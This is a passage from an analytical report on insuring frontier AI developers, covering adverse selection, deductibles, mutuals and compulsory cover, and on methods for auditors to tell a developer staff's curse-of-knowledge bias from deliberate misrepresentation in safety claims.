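Under the 1989 formula, a safe developer with a bias weight of 0.5 expects the insurer to estimate $4 million, halfway between $6 million and $2 million. The table shows the estimate each type of developer expects, in millions of dollars.

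| Developer | Most it would pay | Quote it expects, w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | Actual quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6, then 10 |
| Unsafe | 11 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6, then 10 |

The insurer calculates the quote from its own information, so even complete bias in every developer leaves the premium where it was.

A mistake by the insurer does change the premium. Suppose the insurer only partly understands that safe developers refuse a high price, and so charges $8 million instead of $10 million. Safe developers still don't buy, so the insurer loses $2 million on each policy, and the unsafe developers who buy gain that amount.

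### What the bias can still change

A developer's bias can affect whether it applies for cover. Applications take staff time, so a developer applies only if it expects a quote it could accept. A safe developer with a bias of 0.5 expects a quote of $4 million and doesn't apply. One with a bias above 0.75 expects a quote below $3 million and applies, but then gets the same high quote as everyone else and declines it.

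The bias's effect on disclosure is more important. Suppose an audit can prove to the insurer that a developer is safe, which cuts its premium to $2 million. An unbiased safe developer gains $1 million from the policy at that price, so it would pay up to $1 million for the audit. A biased safe developer who thinks there is an even chance that the insurer already knows it is safe would pay only half as much. If the audit costs $700,000, the biased developer doesn't order it and stays uninsured.

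But an insurer's quote also gives the developer quick feedback. A safe developer that expected to pay $2 million and is quoted $6 million learns that the insurer can't see how careful it is, and can still order the audit. An unsafe developer that expected $8 million and is quoted $6 million has no reason to point out what the insurer missed, so that error isn't corrected.

The bias might also discourage lying. If the insurer took developers at their word, an unsafe developer could get a $2 million premium by claiming to be safe. Without bias, lying stops being worthwhile once the chance that the insurer will later discover the lie and refuse to pay reaches about 73%. For a developer with a bias of 0.5, the threshold falls to 64% if it expects an insurer that already knows the truth to turn a liar away. As with sellers of AI systems, a moderate bias only slightly reduces how much checking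 the other side must do.

### Letting the developer propose a premium

*Bargaining under the Illusion of Transparency* (Madarász, 2021) studies buyers who overestimate the chance that the seller knows their private information. The seller earns more by letting such a buyer name a price first than by posting a price.

A simplified example shows why this could happen. A collector values a painting at $100, but the dealer doesn't know this. She thinks he would hold out for $90 if he knew and accept $60 if he didn't. A $60 bid gains her $40 if he doesn't know and nothing if he does, while a $90 bid gains her $10 either way. She bids $90 if she thinks the chance that he knows is above 75%. A dealer who posts a price has to charge every customer the same amount, whereas these bids are higher from customers who value the painting more.

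Madarász also finds that a seller can benefit from being less committed to a price. In the standard theory this hurts the seller, because buyers wait for a discount. The model's predictions fit existing experiments on bargaining.

An insurer would have difficulty copying this by asking developers to propose their own premiums, because an insurance policy costs far more if the customer is unsafe, whereas the painting costs the dealer the same whoever buys it. Most of an unsafe developer's higher bid goes to covering its higher losses, and the insurer loses heavily on any unsafe developer that bids low.

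Suppose safe developers propose a premium of $2 million. An unsafe developer gains $1 million by honestly proposing $10 million, or $9 million by copying the safe developers if the insurer doesn't know it is unsafe. If it believes an insurer who knew would refuse to cover it, it stays honest only if its bias is at least 8/9, or about 0.89. The insurer makes no profit at these premiums. To earn $500,000 on each policy, it would need developers with a bias of at least 0.94.

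The insurer also loses money if more than one in seven unsafe developers copies the safe ones, even at a premium of $3 million, the most a safe developer would pay. It could still ask developers to propose a premium and treat a surprisingly high proposal as a warning, but they would probably soon learn to bid low.

### Letting the developer choose a deductible

In 1976, the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed that insurers can use a menu of policies to separate customers whose risks they can't observe. Low-risk customers accept a large deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) in return for a low premium, while high-risk customers prefer to pay more for fuller cover.

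In this example, every loss is $100 million, and the yearly chance of a loss is 2% for safe developers and 10% for unsafe ones. The insurer offers full cover for a $10 million premium and a small policy priced for safe developers. The example assumes that covering half of a loss is worth half as much as covering all of it.

1. If the small policy covered half of a loss, it would cost $1 million. It would be worth $5.5 million to an unsafe developer, who would gain more from it than from full cover.
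2. To keep unsafe developers out, the insurer has to shrink the policy until they gain no more than the $1 million they get from full cover.
3. This happens when the policy covers one ninth of a loss, or about $11 million. The premium is about $220,000 and the deductible about $89 million.

Safe developers now get some insurance, but each gains only about $110,000 from it, compared with $1 million if the insurer knew they were safe.

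The curse of knowledge doesn't affect a developer's choice between the two policies. The insurer sells either one at the listed price to anyone who wants it, so the developer doesn't have to guess what the insurer knows. An insurer could therefore learn more by asking developers to propose a deductible rather than a premium. Bearing the first $89 million of any loss costs a safe developer about $1.8 million a year on average and an unsafe one $8.9 million, so an unsafe developer would find it hard to pass as safe by offering this deductible.

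However, choosing the small policy is a reliable signal of safety only if developers know their own risk. An unsafe developer that sincerely believes it is safe will choose the small policy and cost the insurer five times the expected amount. A large deductible is also a weak signal if the developer couldn't pay it, and victims might then go without compensation. If fewer than one in nine developers were unsafe, safe ones would prefer a single full policy for everyone. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that competition between insurers may then leave no stable set of policies.

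### Exclusions in 2026

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to exclude AI from business policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's lawyer could end the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint.

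Insurers may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG, for example, has secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to a warning reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told Saini that broad exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available.

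The insurer in the example knows the average risk, but real insurers often know much less. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers said they can't always tell whether a customer uses AI at all. CSIS considers this information gap the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, and sees the exclusions as a sign of the market shrinking as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

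Adverse selection may not be the cause of the exclusions. Insurers might withdraw even if they knew as much about the risks as their customers do, because a single fault could hit thousands of customers at once. CSIS gives no figures on whether safer customers leave first. If they don't, better audits of individual customers will bring back less cover than CSIS hopes.

Demand for AI cover is also uncertain. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, over 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, but businesses may be more reluctant to buy it than this suggests. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, expects difficult conversations about budgets. Snape (2026) reports in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* that businesses may not buy until they have seen real losses.

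### Cover that depends on tests

A few insurers sell cover for AI and require evidence in return. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in cover per customer. Customers must meet AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test their agents every quarter. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. Setting a target works well for frequent errors that both sides can count, but not for rare disasters.

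AXA XL's AI insurance covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's model, such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that insurers can more easily check a customer that controls the model. The customers who know least about their AI are therefore the hardest to insure, even though they can hide the least from an insurer.

A good enough test can win back safe developers, which a developer's bias cannot do. If every safe developer in the example passes, the insurer can charge $3 million or less, low enough to attract them, provided the test catches at least six out of seven unsafe developers. Nobody knows how many AIUC-1 would catch, because there are too few losses to compare with its results.

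Cyber insurance gives reason for caution, because insurers did not check customers carefully even though they had money at stake. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced.

Available cover is also small compared with what frontier developers could owe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and it is using its own money.

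### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that the market will insure AI catastrophes without government intervention. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. An 8% premium would cover a full payout every 12 or 13 years, before expenses, so insurers are presumably charging a lot for their own uncertainty. Trout expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million.

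Trout proposes requiring the few frontier AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and encouraging them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

If both types of developer in the example had to buy insurance at $6 million, every policy would sell and the total gain would return to $2 million for each pair. But the safe developer would pay $3 million more than the policy is worth to it, while the unsafe one would save $5 million. A flat premium also gives neither developer a reason to become safer, so the insurer still has to learn which developers are safe.

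A mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures, might price these risks better than an outside insurer. Its members could lend it engineers who know what to ask, and they would want to watch each other because they share the losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that a mutual enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. American Nuclear Insurers, though not a mutual, offers a precedent for technical inspection. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

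AI developers may be less willing to open their files because the other members are their closest rivals. Anthropic has already withheld evidence from METR's public report to avoid helping other developers. Engineers from rival companies might also take the same things for granted and not ask about them.

The proposal comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Trout works for AIUC, which Kvist and Dattani co-founded, and a company that sells AI insurance could gain from rules that make developers buy it. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), Trout finished the earlier research before joining AIUC and without its funding.

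The largest developers could avoid outside scrutiny by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive can learn everything its parent knows, but the parent controls how strict the captive is and still bears any loss the captive doesn't pass on to other insurers. For these reasons, Trout would not let captives satisfy the insurance requirement.

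### Insurers instead of auditors chosen by developers

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that compulsory liability insurance would be better than letting developers choose and pay their auditors. Weil criticises proposals for the government to license private bodies, called "independent verification organisations", to check developers. One such proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. Weil compares these bodies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because the companies they rated could switch to another agency.

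An insurer that is too lenient has to pay when something goes wrong. It could hire the same experts an auditor would and make a developer fix problems as a condition of cover. Weil points out that fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, when it began testing electrical equipment in 1894. Insurers would also charge more for systems they couldn't assess, which would reward developers for explaining their systems.

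This incentive would correct some of the omissions that the curse of knowledge causes. A developer whose premium is high because its test methods are unclear has a reason to describe them, even if its staff thought they were obvious. But as with the initial quote, a developer has no reason to question a premium that is too low.

CSIS replies that the government would license the verifiers and that some bills would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer could also use a verifier's report while keeping its own money at stake. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing model, sponsored the CSIS report. Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, regularly advises policymakers on AI and lists no ties to insurers.

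Weil's objection to the verifiers seems right, but developers would choose their insurers too. If several insurers estimate the same risk and the cheapest wins the contract, the winner will often be the one that underestimated the risk the most, which is the winner's curse again. Weil expects insurers that make such mistakes to lose money, which is plausible for common claims but could take decades for rare ones. The losses may also fall on someone other than the party that made the mistake. Armilla, for instance, is an agent that sells AI policies backed by Lloyd's syndicates, so most of the capital at risk belongs to the syndicates.

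### Scarce data, shared failures and very large losses

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses. AI has few such records, and the losses vary enormously. CSIS lists both an award of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot's false answer and a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic, so an average loss is close to meaningless.

Weil replies that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more when they were unsure. Trout's review of four kinds of catastrophe insurance partly supports this. Insurers did fairly well with risks they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with risks they hadn't considered, such as the September 11 attacks. A developer could help most by telling its insurer about dangers the insurer has never thought of, but staff with the curse of knowledge may wrongly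 assume the insurer already knows about them.

An insurer with perfect information about each customer would still be exposed to shared failures. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and its yearly payout will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses use the same model and can only fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. That case is a serious concern because three providers are behind most AI agents.

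The largest losses also weaken Weil's main argument, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and its insurer can pay at most $500 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is $500,000, so the premium would reflect only 1% of the expected damage. Weil therefore wants public oversight of extreme risks as well, and expects the precautions that prevent ordinary losses to prevent some catastrophes too.

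Most plans for larger losses spread them in layers. American nuclear law requires each operator to carry its own insurance, then charges the whole industry for losses above that. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a similar system, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal support for the rarest disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make frontier developers share liability for damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. Government support could make developers and insurers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses.

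AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could also sell catastrophe bonds, which would pay investors high interest but lose them their money if a disaster happened. Investors would probably know even less about the developer than an insurer does, so adverse selection could return, with the riskiest developers most eager to sell bonds.

Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe that almost happened. This doesn't depend on a premium, but courts would first have to learn about the near miss.

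## How could one tell bias from strategy in a safety claim?

An insurer or auditor who finds that a safety claim was misleading needs to know why before deciding how to respond. If the developer's staff lied, a penalty may stop them from lying again. If they forgot that outsiders hadn't seen the test results, a penalty will do little, but a better reporting form may help a lot. Both cases can produce the same document, so an investigator has to find out what the staff believed about the risk and what they thought the auditor believed.

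### Four explanations

The curse of knowledge leads staff to expect the auditor's estimate to be closer to their own than it is, whether their own is higher or lower. Biased staff therefore leave out good news, such as a second safeguard that everyone at the company takes for granted, as well as bad news.

Deliberate exaggeration only makes a product look better. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes an experiment by Cain and colleagues in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. When the advisers' pay rose with the other person's guess, they gave estimates that were too high. A developer with this motive publishes a lower risk estimate than the one it privately believes. To avoid being caught, it also needs an accurate idea of what the auditor can't see.

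Overconfidence shows up in a developer's private estimate. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) follows Moore and Healy in separating three forms: overrating one's own ability, the precision of one's information, or oneself compared with others. A developer might think its safeguards work better than they do, give too narrow a range for the risk, or wrongly believe it is more careful than its rivals. Even professionals often give ranges that are too narrow. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which American chief financial officers gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return, but the ranges contained it 33% of the time.

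Plain ignorance also makes the private estimate wrong, but in either direction. Staff who know that they are ignorant will give a wide range.

| Cause | Private estimate of the risk | Forecast of the auditor's estimate | Public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curse of knowledge | May be right | Too close to the private estimate | Leaves out both good and bad news |
| Strategy | May be right | Accurate | Safer than the private estimate |
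| Overconfidence | Too low, or too narrow a range | May be accurate | Matches the private estimate |
| Ignorance | Wrong in either direction | May be accurate | Matches the private estimate |

A misleading safety claim can have several causes at once, and one can produce another. Danz (2014), in *The curse of knowledge increases self-selection into competition*, found that the bias can make people overrate themselves compared with others and enter competitions too readily. A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals is therefore weak evidence about which mistake its staff are making.

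The illusion of transparency, the belief that one's thoughts and feelings show more than they do, is closely related to the curse of knowledge and hard to separate from it. *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations* (2003) found that negotiators who tried to hide their preferences thought they had revealed more than they had. A further study in the paper showed that the curse of knowledge couldn't fully explain this. An engineer might similarly leave a meeting with an auditor convinced that her worry about a filter showed on her face. One possible check is to give the same facts to a colleague who wasn't at the meeting. If the colleague also expects the auditor to know about the filter, the engineer's belief probably comes from knowing the facts rather than from feeling that her worry showed.

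### A test with four numbers

An auditor could separate most of these causes by collecting four estimates of the same risk. The procedure below is a proposal based on the 1989 method for measuring the bias weight.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a precise event, such as "within a year of release, someone uses the model to carry out a serious cyberattack".
2. The developer's safety staff each write down their own estimate of its probability, using everything they know.
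3. They read the file that the company will disclose, and forecast the probability that the auditor will give after reading only that file.
4. The auditor reads the file and writes down an estimate, without having seen the staff's answers.
5. The developer gives the auditor full access, and the auditor estimates the probability again.

Suppose the staff's private estimate is 2%, the auditor's first estimate is 10%, and the staff forecast that it would be 6%. The bias weight is

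w = (6 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.5

The staff expected the auditor to be halfway to their own view.

The auditor's second estimate helps show whether the private estimate was accurate. If it falls to 3%, the file probably left out reassuring evidence. If it stays at 10%, the staff may be overconfident, though the auditor could also be too cautious. If it rises to 15% because the auditor's own tests find a flaw nobody at the company knew about, ignorance is the better explanation. In all three cases w is still 0.5, because the formula doesn't use the second estimate.

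The more worrying case is the reverse, where the private estimate is 10% and the auditor says 2%. Staff who forecast that the auditor will say 6% again have a w of 0.5, and believe the auditor already shares much of their concern. If they forecast 2% instead, they know that the file has reassured the auditor more than it should have. If the company also tells the public that the risk is about 2%, this suggests strategy.

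### Why an unbiased forecast can look biased

The auditor has to make the first estimate from the file alone. If the staff instead predict what the auditor will think after running some tests, even an unbiased forecast will lean towards their own view.

Suppose the staff think there is a 2% chance that a model has a particular flaw, and the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance. The auditor is about to run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time.

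- If the test finds the flaw, the auditor's estimate should rise to 50%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 1.2%.
- The staff, who think the flaw unlikely, put the chance of a positive result at 11.6%.
- Their best forecast of the auditor's new estimate is therefore 0.116 × 50% + 0.884 × 1.2%, or about 6.9%.

The formula gives a w of 0.39 for that forecast, although the staff have made no mistake and only expect the test to prove them right.

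Real people reason roughly this way. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict how someone else's opinion of a factual statement would change with new evidence. Participants who initially agreed with the other person expected no change on average. Those who disagreed expected the evidence to move the other person closer to their own opinion. They expected almost as much movement from weak evidence as from strong, which does not fit the theory.

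Even when the file's contents are held constant, the staff may not know how the auditor will read it. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives the general rule that a person who doesn't know the true state of the world should forecast the average opinion in each possible state, and weight those forecasts by how likely they think each state is. So staff who believe a system is safe may reasonably expect the auditor to have heard good things about it elsewhere.

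A comparison group of employees who haven't seen the private test results would deal with much of this. They could read the same file and make the same forecast. If they forecast 9% and the informed staff forecast 6%, one point of the informed staff's four-point error probably comes from misjudging auditors in general. Replacing the auditor's 10% with 9% gives w = (6 − 9) / (2 − 9), or about 0.43. The 1989 experiments had a similar group, the Chicago students who guessed without knowing the actual earnings.

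### Getting honest answers

The forecast of the auditor's estimate is the easiest number to reward for accuracy, because that estimate arrives within weeks. A simple scheme subtracts the square of each person's error from a bonus, so people do best on average by giving their true expectation. The private estimate is much harder to reward, because if an event has a 2% chance of happening, the fact that it didn't happen is almost no evidence of who was right.

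A dishonest developer could exploit this gap. Suppose its staff believe the risk is 20% but write down 3%, correctly forecast that the auditor will say 2%, and publish 3%. Their records would show no bias and no exaggeration. Only the auditor's second estimate or an older internal document would reveal the deception. Investigators should therefore prefer estimates that staff wrote down before anyone planned the audit, and should collect them from individuals rather than accept a single company figure.

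Dishonest staff might pretend to be biased. If regulators treated a high w as a sign of innocence, a developer that knew its file had misled the auditor could forecast 6% instead of 2% and look merely forgetful. The measurement therefore works best if regulators are no more lenient when w is high.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. A written estimate of 10% could appear in a lawsuit or alarm customers, so company lawyers would have good reason to keep staff from writing it down. An independent body could keep the answers sealed and publish only averages across companies, but there are so few frontier developers that a reader might guess which company an unusual figure came from.

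Assessors who already work inside developers could collect some of the numbers with little extra work. When METR compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report, it had a private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, a public claim and its own calculation. It did not have Anthropic's forecast of what readers would conclude from the public version, so nobody can tell whether the staff expected readers to understand that the true figure was close to two.

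### How many cases would be enough?

A single audit provides little evidence for telling bias from strategy. If the staff's forecast is off by three points for random reasons, w is off by almost 0.4 when the private estimate and the auditor's are eight points apart, and by 1.5 when they are two points apart. Camerer and colleagues had a similar problem and excluded three companies for which they could not measure the bias. Individual changes were also noisy. Their traders' bias fell on average with experience, but 37% of the clear changes were increases.

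Asking twenty employees instead of one reduces the random error, but all twenty are still judging one file from one company. It would probably be better to ask about many separate facts. Suppose the staff list 30 things they know about a system and estimate that the auditor will learn 70% of them from the file. A quiz then shows that the auditor has learned 12, or 40%. Since the staff know all 30, the formula becomes

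w = (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5

This version doesn't require a private estimate of a rare disaster. The quiz would have to include some false statements so that the questions didn't give away the answers.

It also gives a clearer test for strategy. Suppose 15 of the facts are reassuring and 15 are worrying. The curse of knowledge is a good explanation if the auditor has learned six of each and the staff expected ten or eleven of each. It is a very poor explanation if the auditor has learned eleven reassuring facts and one worrying fact, and the staff predicted exactly that.

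A reviewer can make a rougher version of the same comparison using past documents. If innocent mistakes are equally likely to make a system look better or worse, two mistakes will both make it look better a quarter of the time, so the two flattering errors in Anthropic's account of its employee survey prove little. Five mistakes would all be flattering about 3% of the time. Both figures assume that the mistakes were independent and that the reviewer looked equally hard for unflattering ones.

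Repeated audits provide another kind of evidence. After an auditor points out that a report should have stated the number of attempts, staff who simply forgot it have no reason to omit it next time, while strategic staff may include it but drop another inconvenient detail. But a developer that has seen an auditor's earlier estimates will also forecast the next one better, so a falling w could mean that the staff have become better at either explaining or hiding.

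### If auditors expect the bias

This report has so far assumed that the auditor takes the file at face value. *The Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2018) tested whether less-informed people anticipate the bias of better-informed people. In the experiment, principals judged how well agents would do at a task. Principals with extra information overestimated how often agents without it would succeed. The agents anticipated this, and according to the 2014 version, *Biases of Others*, their anticipation showed both in their guesses about what the principals believed and in the payment schemes they chose.

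The agents anticipated only part of this bias. In the model of projection equilibrium, people also exaggerate how well others know *their* position, so they underestimate how badly others will misjudge them. A person with a bias of w misses w² of the other side's bias. In the audit example, an auditor with a w of 0.5 thinks the developer is equally likely to know that her estimate is 10% or to make the usual mistake and expect 6%. She therefore expects a forecast of 8% on average, which allows for only half of the developer's error. Madarász and colleagues found that the distribution of both biases across participants closely matched this relationship. The experiment concerned performance at a task rather than safety reports, but an auditor who depends on a developer's staff for explanations is in much the same position as the agents.

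An auditor who expects the bias can learn from an honest forecast. If she knows that w is 0.5, has reached 10% herself and hears that the staff expected 6%, she can calculate their private estimate as 10 + (6 − 10) / 0.5, or 2%. The result depends heavily on w, though. It would be 5% if w were 0.8, and an impossible −6% if w were 0.25.

An auditor who expects the bias may stop treating a missing test result as a warning, because she knows that honest staff leave out obvious things. That would make it easier for dishonest staff to leave out results on purpose. She should ask for the result whatever the reason it is missing. She might also state in her report exactly what the developer showed her, since staff who think she could see a flaw will blame her for missing it.

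### Matching the remedy to the cause

Trial readers are the most direct remedy for the curse of knowledge. Before a developer sends a report to an auditor, someone with the right technical training but no inside knowledge reads it and writes down an estimate of the risk, how they think the testers ran each test, and what they had to guess. The report's writers then compare these notes with what they thought they had said.

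Testing a report on a trial reader seems more promising than reminding staff that outsiders know less. In *Failures in Forecasting*, people who had worked on a tedious task projected their own feelings onto others when guessing how willing those others were to continue it, even when the difference in situation was obvious. A trial reader doesn't have to imagine being uninformed. But each reader can do this only once for a given system, and no reader can notice that a flaw has been left out if the report never hints at it. Strategic staff can also ignore a reader's complaints, or use them to learn which omissions go unnoticed.

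Standard disclosure lists reduce both accidental and strategic omissions. An employee who thinks the number of attempts is too obvious to mention has to fill in the box anyway. A developer that wants to hide the number has to leave a visible gap or write something false. Lists are less effective against omissions that their writers didn't foresee, and an overconfident developer will still give overconfident answers.

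Penalties for false statements mainly address strategy. They can't deter staff from leaving out something they believe the auditor already knows, although a large penalty might persuade a company to pay for trial readers. If the law punishes false statements but not omissions, strategic developers can omit information instead. Penalties also make the proposed test harder to run, because they give developers a reason not to write down private estimates, which are the best evidence that a public claim was a lie. A regulator could require developers to keep these estimates and treat a missing record as a violation.

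Merely telling readers that the developer has an interest in the outcome may not help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that, in the coin-jar experiment, disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest could make the problem worse.

Overconfident staff believe what they say, so neither trial readers nor penalties will change their estimate much. They need a second estimate from someone with full access, and even new evidence may not persuade them to accept it. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* found that forecasters were far too optimistic about an intervention that had no effect, and that self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to information that it didn't work. Developers could be asked to write down, before a test, which result would make them raise their estimate, so that a bad result is at least harder to explain away.

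Against ignorance, only more testing and better reporting of near misses will help.

An auditor often will not know whether an omission came from bias or strategy, so the order of remedies matters. Trial readers and disclosure lists take little effort and do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, whereas penalizing an honest omission may teach staff to write less down. It seems reasonable to start with the lists and trial readers, and to investigate for deception if the remaining omissions consistently make the product look better.
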